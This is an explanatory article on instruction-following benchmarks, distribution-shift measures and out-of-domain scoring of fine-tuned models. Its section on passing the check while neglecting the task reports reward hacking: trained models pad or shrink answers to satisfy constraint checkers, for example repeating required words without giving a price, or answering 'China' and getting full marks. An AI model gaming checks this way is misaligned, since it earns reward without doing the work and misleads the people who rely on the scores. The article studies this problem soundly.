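In November 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 77% of IFEval's prompts on the strict check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that by mid-2025 many leading models scored above 80%, some with only 2 billion parameters. They argue that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints, and point out that developers commonly generate training data for following checkable constraints. The makers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, combined synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. IFEval is an in-distribution test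 for a model trained this way, even if none of the benchmark's 541 prompts appeared in training.

*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) reports that an n-gram search found no overlap between IFEval and its training data, "thus eliminating any contamination concerns". But a model trained on thousands of answers without commas has been trained on one of IFEval's constraints, however its training prompts worded the request.

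### IFBench and its new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench in July 2025 to test models on constraints the models had not been trained on. They collected constraints from people outside the team who had tried them on language models, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept the 58 that a Python function could check. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number.

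They attached most of these constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Because a model has seen neither the request nor the constraint, it cannot do well by remembering either. Human annotators then checked that each pair made sense, since a constraint about code, for example, does not fit a request for a summary. The final benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. Eleven of the 58 constraints are complete prompts, such as an instruction to count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7.

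The team released 29 more constraints for training, called IFTrain. They took requests from a public fine-tuning dataset and attached up to six constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to each. They then trained models on these prompts by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using the checking functions to score 16 answers to each prompt.

The table gives accuracy before and after this training. The team could not test the last two models beforehand because these pretrained models had not yet learned a chat format.

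| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |

Pyatkin and colleagues take the large differences between IFEval and IFBench scores as a sign of overfitting. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, and a sentence made only of words with prime-number lengths would be hard to write even after training on that constraint. The prompts differ too, since IFEval's are synthetic and most of IFBench's come from real users. To separate these causes, a benchmark builder could add IFEval's constraints to the WildChat requests used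 in IFBench and train a comparison model on IFBench's constraints.

The training clearly raised IFBench scores, but some of the gain may come from practice on similar constraints. The team writes that IFTrain's constraints don't overlap with the test's, yet both published lists include putting a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Both also include writing palindromes (one in IFTrain, ten in IFBench) and copying a span of text (counted in characters in IFTrain, in words in IFBench). The team doesn't break down its published results by how close each test constraint is to the training set, so we can't tell how much of the gain is generalisation.

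A comparison with DPO suggests that reinforcement learning helps mainly with familiar constraints. When the team trained the Tülu model with each method on the same prompts, the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3).

### Passing the check while neglecting the task

All three of these answers to the bridge prompt pass both checks:

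| Answer | Words | Uses of "bridge" | As a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Mill Lane bridge will close on 3 March for six weeks of repairs. Buses will use the Station Road bridge instead." | 22 | 2 | Accurate |
| "The bridge will stay open. The council has no plans to repair the bridge." | 14 | 2 | False |
| "Bridge bridge." | 2 | 2 | Empty |

The checking functions check only the constraints, so training a model on their scores does not favour the first answer. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what the developer wanted. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' models was asked to work out the most profitable price for a flower shop's plants while using certain words and writing at least 972 words. It repeated the required words over and over and never mentioned a price.

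The paper's other tests suggest that this was not an isolated case. When GPT-4.1 rated answers with the constraints removed from the prompts, it gave higher ratings to those written before the training. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the chat test, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward model's score to the reward brought this back to 31.6, but that version scored only 30 on IFBench, losing most of the improvement on new constraints.

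In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. The model's median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of its answers were under 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and got full marks.

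### LIFT-Bench scores the task as well

Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs built LIFT-Bench in October 2026 so that the score would include the main task. Most of its 784 prompts give a topic and an outline and ask for a document. Each constraint applies to one section, and the scorer checks only that section. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event back to its first official tournament. A program can check the first two requirements, and a model judges the third.

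The example also shows that automatically generated constraints can conflict, because a German text would normally use the word "Turnier". The team relied on each constraint generator to avoid conflicts and did not check the finished combinations.

Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other constraints for 90%. Goldstein and colleagues say that a response which meets every formatting constraint without being a meaningful document scores close to zero. Their formula doesn't support this if "formatting" includes requirements such as language and word counts, because these belong to the 90%. If half of a document's constraints are of this kind, a response that follows the outline and meets them, but has none of the required content, scores:

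0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

An answer that neglects the content still loses nearly half the marks, which seems to have been enough to prevent the collapse in training. When the team trained the same Qwen model on LIFT-Train, a companion set scored in the same way, the model's median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. Training on a version without outlines, which is closer to IFTrain's format, also avoided the collapse. The content requirements are therefore the most likely reason for the difference, although the two training sets also cover different topics.

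The next table compares the two training sets after 180 steps. Its IFBench scores are the most recent here, but they come from a 2024 model.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

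Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points, close to the gain that Pyatkin and colleagues reported for their Qwen model, so the improvement is repeatable. But neither training set helped much on tests that resemble the other. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two sets of mostly human-written instructions, are new to both versions of the model. The changes on them are all under 2 points and have no published error margins, though Goldstein and colleagues count the small gains in favour of LIFT-Train. LIFT-Train avoids the degenerate answers, but this is little evidence that it teaches a model to follow unfamiliar constraints.

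The team also tested 17 models, many of them released in 2026, on LIFT-Bench itself. The table gives average scores for five of them, with and without the outline. Without the outline, every constraint applies to the whole document.

| Model | With outline | Without outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
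| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Strong models do worse without the outline, even though those prompts have far fewer constraints. The scores are more recent than the 2025 IFBench results, in which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, but they measure something different and can't be used to predict how 2026 models would do on IFBench. They may also be somewhat too high, because in a sample of 305 judged constraints, the model judge passed 45 of the 78 answers that people had marked as failures.

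### Fresh articles with familiar constraints

Builders can also combine checkable constraints with new documents. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) gave models recent Guardian articles and asked them to summarise, paraphrase or simplify each one, or write a story based on it. They added several random constraints to each request, drawn from the 16 of IFEval's 25 kinds that they considered realistic. The score depends only on whether the answer meets the constraints, so a nonsensical summary could get full marks here too.

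LiveBench's maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month and keep new questions private for a month. *Position* (2026) describes the same schedule and counts 21 datasets in seven categories, up from 18 tasks in six. But the monthly rate is an average across the benchmark. The first two updates changed only maths, coding and reasoning questions, so anyone relying on the articles being new should check their dates.

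These tasks shift only the inputs, even with new articles, because the constraints come from IFEval. A builder who wants to know whether new articles or new constraints lower the score more needs four test sets, one for each combination of old or new articles with familiar or new constraints. If the score falls only when the constraints are new, adding more news articles to the fine-tuning data probably won't help. Each summary also needs a separate score for accuracy and coverage.

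### How different are "different" constraints?

Two 2025 papers with overlapping authors report gains on benchmarks they call out-of-domain. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraints in these benchmarks as "entirely different" from its training data. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) calls them only "different" and adds two benchmarks. The papers describe training sets with identical statistics and report the same scores for several models, so they should not count as two independent results.

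Neither paper compares the training constraints with the test constraints in its main text. The training set covers 25 broad types of constraint, including limits on words, sentences and paragraphs, required words in precise places, JSON output, and writing for a particular audience. Few constraints seem likely to be entirely different from those on a list this broad.

Collie, one of the test benchmarks, builds constraints out of words, sentences, paragraphs and passages, and many of them involve counting. It probably differs from the training data mostly in its numbers and combinations. ComplexBench includes chained and conditional instructions, which are new ways of combining requirements. The two benchmarks added in the second paper, AgentIF and MultiChallenge, differ more clearly from the training data. AgentIF's instructions come from real software agents, average 1,723 words and include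 rules for using tools. MultiChallenge tests models in conversations with several turns.

The second paper trained eight models, and their average gains were:

| Benchmark | The paper's label | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | In-domain | 10.1 |
| ComplexBench | Out-of-domain | 3.0 |
| Collie | Out-of-domain | 2.5 |
| AgentIF | Out-of-domain | 2.8 |
| MultiChallenge | Out-of-domain | 3.6 |

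The benchmarks use different scoring rules, so their gains are only roughly comparable, but the models improved about as much on AgentIF and MultiChallenge as on Collie, which looks closest to the training data. The training may therefore have taught something general, such as checking an answer against its requirements. The authors favour a similar explanation because the trained models' answers matched their written reasoning more often. However, the average gain on MultiChallenge depends heavily on two reasoning models, which gained 9.6 and 7.3 points, while the other six gained 2 on average.

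### Levels of novelty

Calling a constraint "unseen" is too vague, because it could mean a new number or a new skill. Sorting test constraints into three levels, based on what the fine-tuning data contain, would be more useful.

| Level | In the fine-tuning data | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| New values | "At most 30 sentences" | "At most 5 sentences" |
| New combinations | Word limits and required words, in separate prompts | A word limit and a required word in one prompt |
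| New kinds | Word limits and required words | Every sentence must be a question |

New wording alone should not count as a level, since the model has practised the same requirement.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the effect of new values. For example, they trained one model on sentence limits from 20 to 40 and tested it on limits from 1 to 20, and they shifted the ranges of other constraints in a similar way. This model consistently scored below one trained on the same range as the test. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values scored as well as the one trained on the test range, and often better. Changing only the numbers in a constraint can therefore lower the score, but a developer can largely prevent this by varying the numbers more in training.

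The evidence on new combinations of constraints is less direct. The same team found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though IFEval has at most three per prompt and IFBench at most two. This suggests that practice at combining constraints helps, but the team didn't hold out particular combinations. A builder could do so by choosing pairs of familiar constraints, removing every training prompt that contains both, and testing the model on those pairs.

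To test new kinds of constraint, one experiment removed one category of IFEval constraints from training at a time. Removing length limits or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter case or formatting made almost no difference. Before this training, the model already met 94% of the formatting constraints, compared with 69% of the length limits, so it had much less to learn about formatting. The result for formatting is therefore not good evidence that formatting skills transfer well from other constraints. A benchmark builder should report the score on the removed category alone, next to the scores of the model before this training and of a model trained on that category.

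Goldstein and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on where constraints apply. When they trained Qwen3-32B only on documents with outlines, its score on prompts without outlines rose from 0.604 to 0.805. Training on both types raised the score to 0.896, so training on outlines alone achieved about 69% of that gain. Training only on documents without outlines achieved about 47% of the corresponding gain on prompts with outlines.

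A constraint's level depends on the model's training data as well as the test. IFBench's requirement to include ten palindromes is a new kind of constraint for a model trained only on IFEval's list, but just a new value of a familiar constraint for one trained on IFTrain. A benchmark builder therefore has to reclassify the constraints for each model with different training data.

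## Measuring the distance between two sets of texts

It is hard to measure how much news articles differ from Reddit posts. Probability theory defines several exact distances between distributions, but computing any of them requires the probability of every possible text, and a benchmark builder has only samples, perhaps 5,000 texts from each source.

The benchmark builder first has to turn each text into something countable, such as a topic label, a list of words, or an embedding vector that can be grouped with similar vectors. If the builder counted whole texts instead, even two random halves of the same dataset would seem to have nothing in common, because all but the shortest texts almost never occur twice. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) takes the embedding approach. It uses an embedding model to give every document a vector of the same size, whatever the document's length,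 and then builds discrete distributions from the vectors. The choice of representation can affect the measured distance as much as the choice of formula.

### A worked example with three topics

Suppose someone has sorted forum posts by topic into relationships, work and cars. The fine-tuning data, P, is 50% relationships, 30% work and 20% cars. The shifted test set, Q, is 20% relationships, 30% work and 50% cars.

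Total variation adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)| = ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3

The distance runs from 0, when the topic shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no topic in common. Here, 30% of the posts would have to change topic for the shares to match.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the shares:

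KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k) ÷ Q(k)) = 0.5 ln 2.5 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.275 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The result measures how much more surprising the fine-tuning posts would be, on average, to someone who expected the test set's shares than to someone who knew the fine-tuning set's actual shares. KL(P‖Q) usually differs from KL(Q‖P), though these particular shares make them equal. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if the fine-tuning data contain a topic that the test set lacks. This happens constantly when the categories are individual words, so researchers often add a small number to every count.

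Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M, which here is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) = 0.066 nats

Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.693 nats, which equals 1 bit.

Another measure of the difference is how accurately a classifier could guess which set a post came from. With equal numbers of posts from each set, the best strategy is to guess "fine-tuning" for relationships, "test" for cars and either one for work, which is right 65% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV).

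If the labels were coarser, and posts about relationships and cars both counted as "personal life", both sets would be 70% personal life and 30% work. Total variation, KL and JS would all be zero, and no classifier using only these labels could do better than 50%, even though the posts themselves had not changed. These distances therefore depend on how the texts are represented, and a better formula cannot recover a difference that the labelling does not capture. Splitting categories more finely can only raise the distances or leave them unchanged.

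### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Nobody knows the best strategy for guessing which set a real text came from, so the builder trains a classifier. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) split each of their two sets into a training part and a test part, trained a classifier to tell the training parts apart, and measured its AUC (area under the curve) on the test parts. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair of texts, one from each set, in the right order, so random guessing gives 50%. With the three topics above, the best possible AUC is 69.5%.

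Some papers convert the classifier's error rate ε, measured on equal numbers of texts from each set, into a proxy A-distance:

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The proxy A-distance is 0 for a classifier at chance and 2 for a perfect one. The best strategy for the three topics has an error rate of 35%, which gives a distance of 0.6, twice the total variation. A real classifier rarely matches the best strategy, so its proxy A-distance is usually too low.

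How much a classifier underestimates the distance between two sets of texts depends on the classifier. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase a set of texts and trained two classifiers to separate the paraphrases from the originals. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs, had an AUC of 76.2%. A small transformer, which can also use grammar and style, reached 99.0%. A paper that reports a classifier distance therefore has to name the classifier.

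### MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human writing, but it works on any two sets of texts. The calculation has six steps:

1. Run each text through a language model, by default GPT-2 large, and keep the final hidden state as its vector.
2. Pool the vectors from both sets and group them into clusters, by default one cluster for every ten texts.
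3. Calculate the share of each set that falls in each cluster. These shares are P and Q.
4. Mix them in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1.
5. For each λ, plot a point at exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)), where c is a constant that the user can set.
6. Measure the area under the resulting curve.

MAUVE falls as the shift grows, from 1 when the two sets have the same cluster shares to near 0 when they hardly overlap. Because it uses both KL terms, the score falls when the test set contains texts that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and also when it lacks texts that are common there.

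If the three topics were the clusters, MAUVE would be about 0.82 with c = 5 and 0.99 with c = 1, so the absolute number means little by itself. Pillutla and colleagues' guide to their *MAUVE* software recommends the measure only for relative comparisons, with identical settings throughout.

The embedding model is one of those settings. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took embeddings from the models they were fine-tuning instead of from GPT-2. This measures the shift in a way that is closer to how the model itself processes text, but it gives the same test set a different distance for every model.

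### The depth-based Δ-score

Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, proposed a score based on how typical each text is of a set. They call this its depth:

D(x, P) = 2 − the average cosine distance between x and the texts in P

Cosine distance is 0 when two embedding vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions, so texts near the centre of the set have the greatest depth. The Δ-score, which the 2023 paper calls Q, compares a random text X from the fine-tuning data with a random text Y from the test set:

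Δ(P, Q) = the probability that D(X, P) ≤ D(Y, P)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the score is about 0.5. A lower score means the test texts tend to be less typical of the fine-tuning data than the fine-tuning texts are. Ignoring ties, the score is 1 minus the AUC of a classifier that uses only depth.

Seegmiller and Preum compared human-written pairs of sentences with pairs written by a language model and got a value of 0.41. They took this to mean that the synthetic pairs were, on average, more central than only 41% of the human ones, which may understate the shift. The formula ranks each test text among the fine-tuning texts, but the paper also describes ranking it among both sets combined. For samples of equal size, combined ranking gives a value halfway between the formula's result and 0.5, so the value can't go below about 0.25. The published test statistics fit combined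 ranking. If 0.41 was computed that way, it corresponds to about 0.31 under the formula.

Two sets of texts can differ and still have a Δ-score of 0.5, because unusually central texts in one half of the test set can cancel out outliers in the other half. A narrow test set, containing only the most typical kind of fine-tuning text, would score above 0.5. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that reducing each text to one number loses information, and recommend using depth alongside other measures.

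The score also depends heavily on the embeddings. In Seegmiller and Preum's later study, prompts from different periods had an average Δ-score of 0.50 with Llama 3 8B embeddings, which suggests no shift, and 0.40 with Qwen2.5 14B embeddings.

### Perplexity under the fine-tuned model

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the text has T tokens y₁ to y_T:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | the tokens before it))

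A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options for each token. To measure a shift, the builder compares the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the test set with its perplexity on held-out fine-tuning data.

The weakness of this comparison is that perplexity mixes two quantities. Per token, on average:

ln(perplexity) = the unpredictability of the test texts + the KL divergence from the test texts to the model

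Only the KL term is a distance, so very predictable text can have a low perplexity even if it is nothing like the fine-tuning data. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested this on reasoning problems to which other researchers had added "and true is true" five times. GPT-2, fine-tuned on normal problems, assigned lower perplexity to the altered ones. Perplexity detected the altered problems with an AUC of 19.6%, far worse than guessing, while a bag-of-words classifier scored 100%.

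Summaries can cause the same problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summariser on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. The model's perplexity on its own output tended to be lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for unseen BBC ones. For CNN articles, it commonly wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. The lower perplexity may be partly because stock phrases like this are easy to predict.

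Pretraining can also hide a shift. Seegmiller and Preum found that perplexity barely distinguished shifted sets of user prompts from random samples, and suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that they assign low perplexity to most of it. Their published values are around 0.01, but perplexity as defined above is never below 1, so they may be reciprocals.

### N-gram overlap

To use n-gram overlap as a distance, the builder calculates it for the whole test set instead of for each item:

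overlap = different n-grams in the test set that also occur in the fine-tuning data ÷ different n-grams in the test set

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain "the bridge will close on Monday" and the test set contains "the bridge will open on Monday". The sentences share 5 of their 6 words and 3 of their 5 pairs of adjacent words, although they contradict each other.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, combines the matching shares p₁ to p₄ for runs of one to four words:

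BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here b is a penalty for texts that are too short. Overlap also rises with the amount of fine-tuning data searched, because a larger collection contains more n-grams.

Two domains can look close by their wording when most people would call them distant. Ren and colleagues tested a translation system on legal texts, which shared 48.8% of their words with its training data, more than any other test set. Only two of the methods they tried did better than chance at telling the legal texts from in-distribution ones, and both scored 51%.

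### When every distant test set gets the same score

A classifier can separate news from both forum posts and chat messages almost perfectly, so its AUC doesn't show which of the two is further from news. Total variation and JS divergence have a similar limit. If two sets share no topics or clusters, total variation is 1 and JS divergence is ln 2, regardless of how different those topics or clusters are.

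This saturation sets in early in Ren and colleagues' results. They trained a simple classifier to separate the summariser's embeddings of XSum articles from its embeddings of general web pages, and used the classifier's score to detect five other datasets. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Test set | Type of text | Classifier | Relative Mahalanobis distance | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
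| CNN/Daily Mail | News | 99.7% | 82.8% | 42.4% |
| Newsroom | News | 95.9% | 93.0% | 66.5% |
| Reddit TIFU | Forum posts | 100.0% | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| ForumSum | Forum conversations | 99.9% | 99.7% | 80.0% |
| SAMSum | Chat-like dialogues | 99.8% | 99.9% | 85.1% |

The classifier rates CNN and the Daily Mail, which are news like the training articles, as almost as easy to detect as forum posts. The Mahalanobis distance does better at telling near from far. If μ is the average of the training embeddings and Σ describes how they spread in each direction, the distance of a new embedding z is:

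MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The relative version subtracts the same distance calculated for general web pages. The raw distance has no upper limit. Ren and colleagues found that other news articles had relative scores between those of XSum and those of the forum posts and dialogues. Converting the scores to an AUC makes distant sets much harder to tell apart, as the last three rows show, so a builder should also report the average raw score.

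Saturated distances are also a poor guide to how well a model will do. Arora and colleagues tested 12 combinations of training and test data from different sources, for sentiment classification and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A bag-of-words classifier told the training data from the test data with an AUC of at least 96.7% every time. Yet compared with accuracy on the training source, accuracy on the other source ranged from 6.9 points higher (trained on RTE, tested on SNLI) to 22.6 points lower (trained on SNLI, tested on RTE).

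### Sample size, length and formatting

Small samples can make two sources look different even when they are the same. Suppose two sources both cover the same 100 topics equally often, and the builder draws 100 texts from each. By chance, some topics will appear three times in one sample and not at all in the other. The expected total variation distance between the samples is about 0.52, although the true distance between the sources is zero. With 10,000 texts from each source, it falls to about 0.06.

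According to the *MAUVE* guide, small samples bias MAUVE in the opposite direction, making two sets look more similar than they are, and each set should contain at least a few thousand texts. This is probably because MAUVE uses fewer clusters by default when there are fewer texts, which hides differences just as merging topics does. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) confirms the bias for a group of text generators. One generator fell from fourth to eighth as the sample grew, so sample size can change rankings as well as scores. The Δ-score seems to need less data. In Seegmiller and Preum's test, its standard deviation was only 0.009 across repeated samples of 500 texts.

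Differences in length or formatting can make a shift look like a change of subject. For example, a classifier could have separated Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit prompts from their news prompts perfectly by looking for a subreddit name. Such markers are easy to remove before measuring, but length needs a separate check. In *ChEmbed* (2025), a classifier using embeddings could tell whether a chemistry passage came from a research paper or an encyclopedia about 95% of the time. The researchers then selected passages of matching length. Word and character counts alone now gave 47.1% accuracy, no better than chance, but the embeddings still gave 93.6%, so length was not the main difference.

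Long documents raise a further problem because MAUVE's software cuts off each text after a set number of tokens. If the limit is 1,024, two sets of long reports with similar introductions could look alike even if their remaining text had little in common.

### A baseline from random splits

To find the distance to expect without any shift, the builder can split one source at random, measure the distance between the halves and repeat this several times. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this for the word frequencies of four large web corpora. The JS divergence was at most 0.0015 bits between two halves of the same corpus and 0.023 to 0.056 bits between different corpora. The distances between corpora are well below the 0.096 bits between the three-topic sets above, but they are too large to be explained by sampling noise.

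The baseline, meaning the score for two sets of texts from the same source, often differs from the value that theory suggests. Seegmiller and Preum measured 72 random pairs of prompt sets and got an average MAUVE of 0.96, a Δ-score of 0.50 and a BLEU of 0.57. A reader who expected identical sources to have a BLEU of 1 would mistake 0.57 for a large shift.

The random split should also keep related texts together the way the real comparison does. Zhao and colleagues shuffled one blogger's posts, divided them into two sets and took several passages from each post. Their transformer classifier told the two sets apart with an AUC of 52.0% with 5 passages per post and 58.6% with 25, because every post had its own subject. If they had shuffled the passages instead, both sets would have contained parts of the same posts, and the baseline would probably have been closer to 50%.

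A significance test cannot replace reporting the distance next to its baseline, because with enough texts almost any difference is statistically significant. Seegmiller and Preum compared ordinary sentences with versions in which a program had changed active verbs to passive ones. With 500 texts on each side, the Δ-score was 0.48, very close to no shift, but the p-value was 0.014.

### Setting the size of a shift by construction

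A benchmark builder can create a shift in steps instead of measuring one after collecting the texts. Arora and colleagues did this for two kinds of shift. A background shift changes features unrelated to the correct label, such as whether a review is about a film or a restaurant when the task is to judge sentiment. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, for example by adding news categories the classifier has never seen.

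They found that different methods work better for the two kinds of shift. Perplexity under GPT-2 detected background shifts better than the classifier's own confidence, a common alternative, in 11 of the 12 combinations mentioned above. When the training data were short film reviews and the test data were Yelp reviews of businesses, for instance, perplexity had an AUC of 98.7%. Confidence had an AUC of only 57.5%, because it was just as high for reviews of restaurants, which the classifier usually labelled correctly. For news categories missing from the training data, confidence did better, with 78.9% to perplexity's 60.2%. Summarisers have no fixed labels, so these results don't transfer directly to them, but they show that a measure can work well for one kind of shift and poorly for another.

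Arora and colleagues controlled the size of a background shift by appending between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to film reviews, using Wikipedia articles for the in-distribution reviews and online comments for the shifted ones. For semantic shift, they started with 40 news categories in the training data and moved them to the shifted set ten at a time. Background shift became easier to detect using perplexity as the appended text grew longer, and semantic shift became easier to detect using confidence as more categories moved.

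With this method, the builder knows the order of the shifts without relying on a distance measure. But appending 200 words is not necessarily twice as large a shift as appending 100, and nobody can say how many words equal ten categories. Also, few real users would paste unrelated comments onto a film review.

For summarisation, a builder can mix the two sources. If a share α of the held-out Reddit posts is replaced with news articles, total variation rises in exact proportion, whatever the representation:

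TV(P, (1 − α)P + αQ) = α × TV(P, Q)

The mixture is a good test of a distance measure, because a measure that does not change steadily as α goes from 0 to 1 is unlikely to rank real test sets correctly. The mixture adds no new information about the summariser, whose average score is a weighted average of its scores on Reddit and on news.

### What each measure captures, misses and costs

| Measure | Captures | Misses | Cost |
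|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation or JS | Differences in how often topics, words or clusters occur | Anything the categories merge; how far apart non-overlapping sets are | Very low once the texts have categories |
| KL | The same, with most weight on items that are rare or absent in the other set | Gives no usable number if an item is absent, unless the builder adjusts the counts | Very low |
| Classifier accuracy, AUC or proxy A-distance | Any difference the classifier can learn, including formatting | The order of distant test sets | Low for word counts; a training run for a transformer |
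| MAUVE | Differences in the mix of texts, in both directions | Differences within a cluster; text after the cut-off | A few thousand texts per set; about 10 minutes on a GPU to embed 5,000 long ones |
| Δ-score | Whether test texts are typical of the fine-tuning data | Differences that cancel out; the direction of the shift | About 500 texts per set, each compared with every fine-tuning text |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | How far embeddings lie from the fine-tuning data, without an upper limit | Differences that the embeddings don't reflect | One pass through the model, plus a sample of general text |
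| Perplexity | Wording that the fine-tuned model finds unlikely | Shifts towards repetitive or stock text, or text familiar from pretraining | One pass through the model, with access to its token probabilities |
| N-gram overlap or BLEU | Shared words and phrases | Paraphrases; changes of meaning in similar wording | Very low |

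## Scoring models on the shifted set

The distance between two sets of texts doesn't measure how well a summariser handles either of them, so the builder also has to run the model on both test sets and score its outputs. Most papers report the generalisation gap, which is the in-distribution score minus the shifted one. Results published by Karouzos and colleagues show why this gap is easy to misread.

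### Three shifts and two models

They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and tested them on three shifts.

| Fine-tuning data | Shifted test set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | CNN/Daily Mail articles | Win rate against the reference summary |
| Questions to engineers on Reddit | Questions to cooks on Reddit | Win rate against an answer that Reddit users preferred |
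| Harmful requests about cybercrime | Harmful requests about violence and physical harm | Rating by an automatic moderation model |

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the first two pairs and saw the two answers in random order.

The team compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with five preference-tuning methods. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, while DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of judgements. The team also tried adding data from the target domain. In one version, pseudo-labelling, a larger Llama model generated new answers to the target prompts, and the team trained the smaller models to prefer these to the original human answers.

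On the cooking questions, every gap was between about −8 and +7 points. In the safety test, pseudo-labelled models refused nearly all harmful requests. Methods differed much more when the data shifted from Reddit to news.

### How the gap misleads

The table gives win rates for Llama models fine-tuned only on Reddit data. The last two columns subtract the score of the base model (Llama before any fine-tuning).

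| Model | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – | – |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 14.60 | 20.11 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 44.90 | 42.13 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 17.60 | 42.82 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −0.67 | 43.73 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO score within 1.6 points of each other on news, but their gaps between Reddit and news differ by up to 47 points, almost entirely because of their Reddit scores. PPO has the smallest gap because it did no better on Reddit than the untuned model. A developer whose users summarise both forum posts and news would do better with DPO than with PPO, since DPO scores 1.6 points lower on news but 45 points higher on Reddit.

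Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that offline methods fail to transfer. The DPO row doesn't support this, but some of their other results do. They trained each offline method on Reddit with and without a prior SFT stage, and the DPO figures above appear to come from the version without it. The other DPO model scored 85.17 on Reddit and 38.29 on news. All six offline versions scored between 35.3 and 58.1 on news, below both GRPO and PPO, so the news scores alone favour reinforcement learning for Llama.

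The pattern does not repeat with OLMo, where PPO scored 41.7 on news, GRPO scored 42.8, and the best Reddit-only model, an ORPO version, scored 54.0. Kirk and colleagues, using an older LLaMA, had found similar gaps for SFT and RLHF on the same two datasets. This evidence is not strong enough to recommend a training method.

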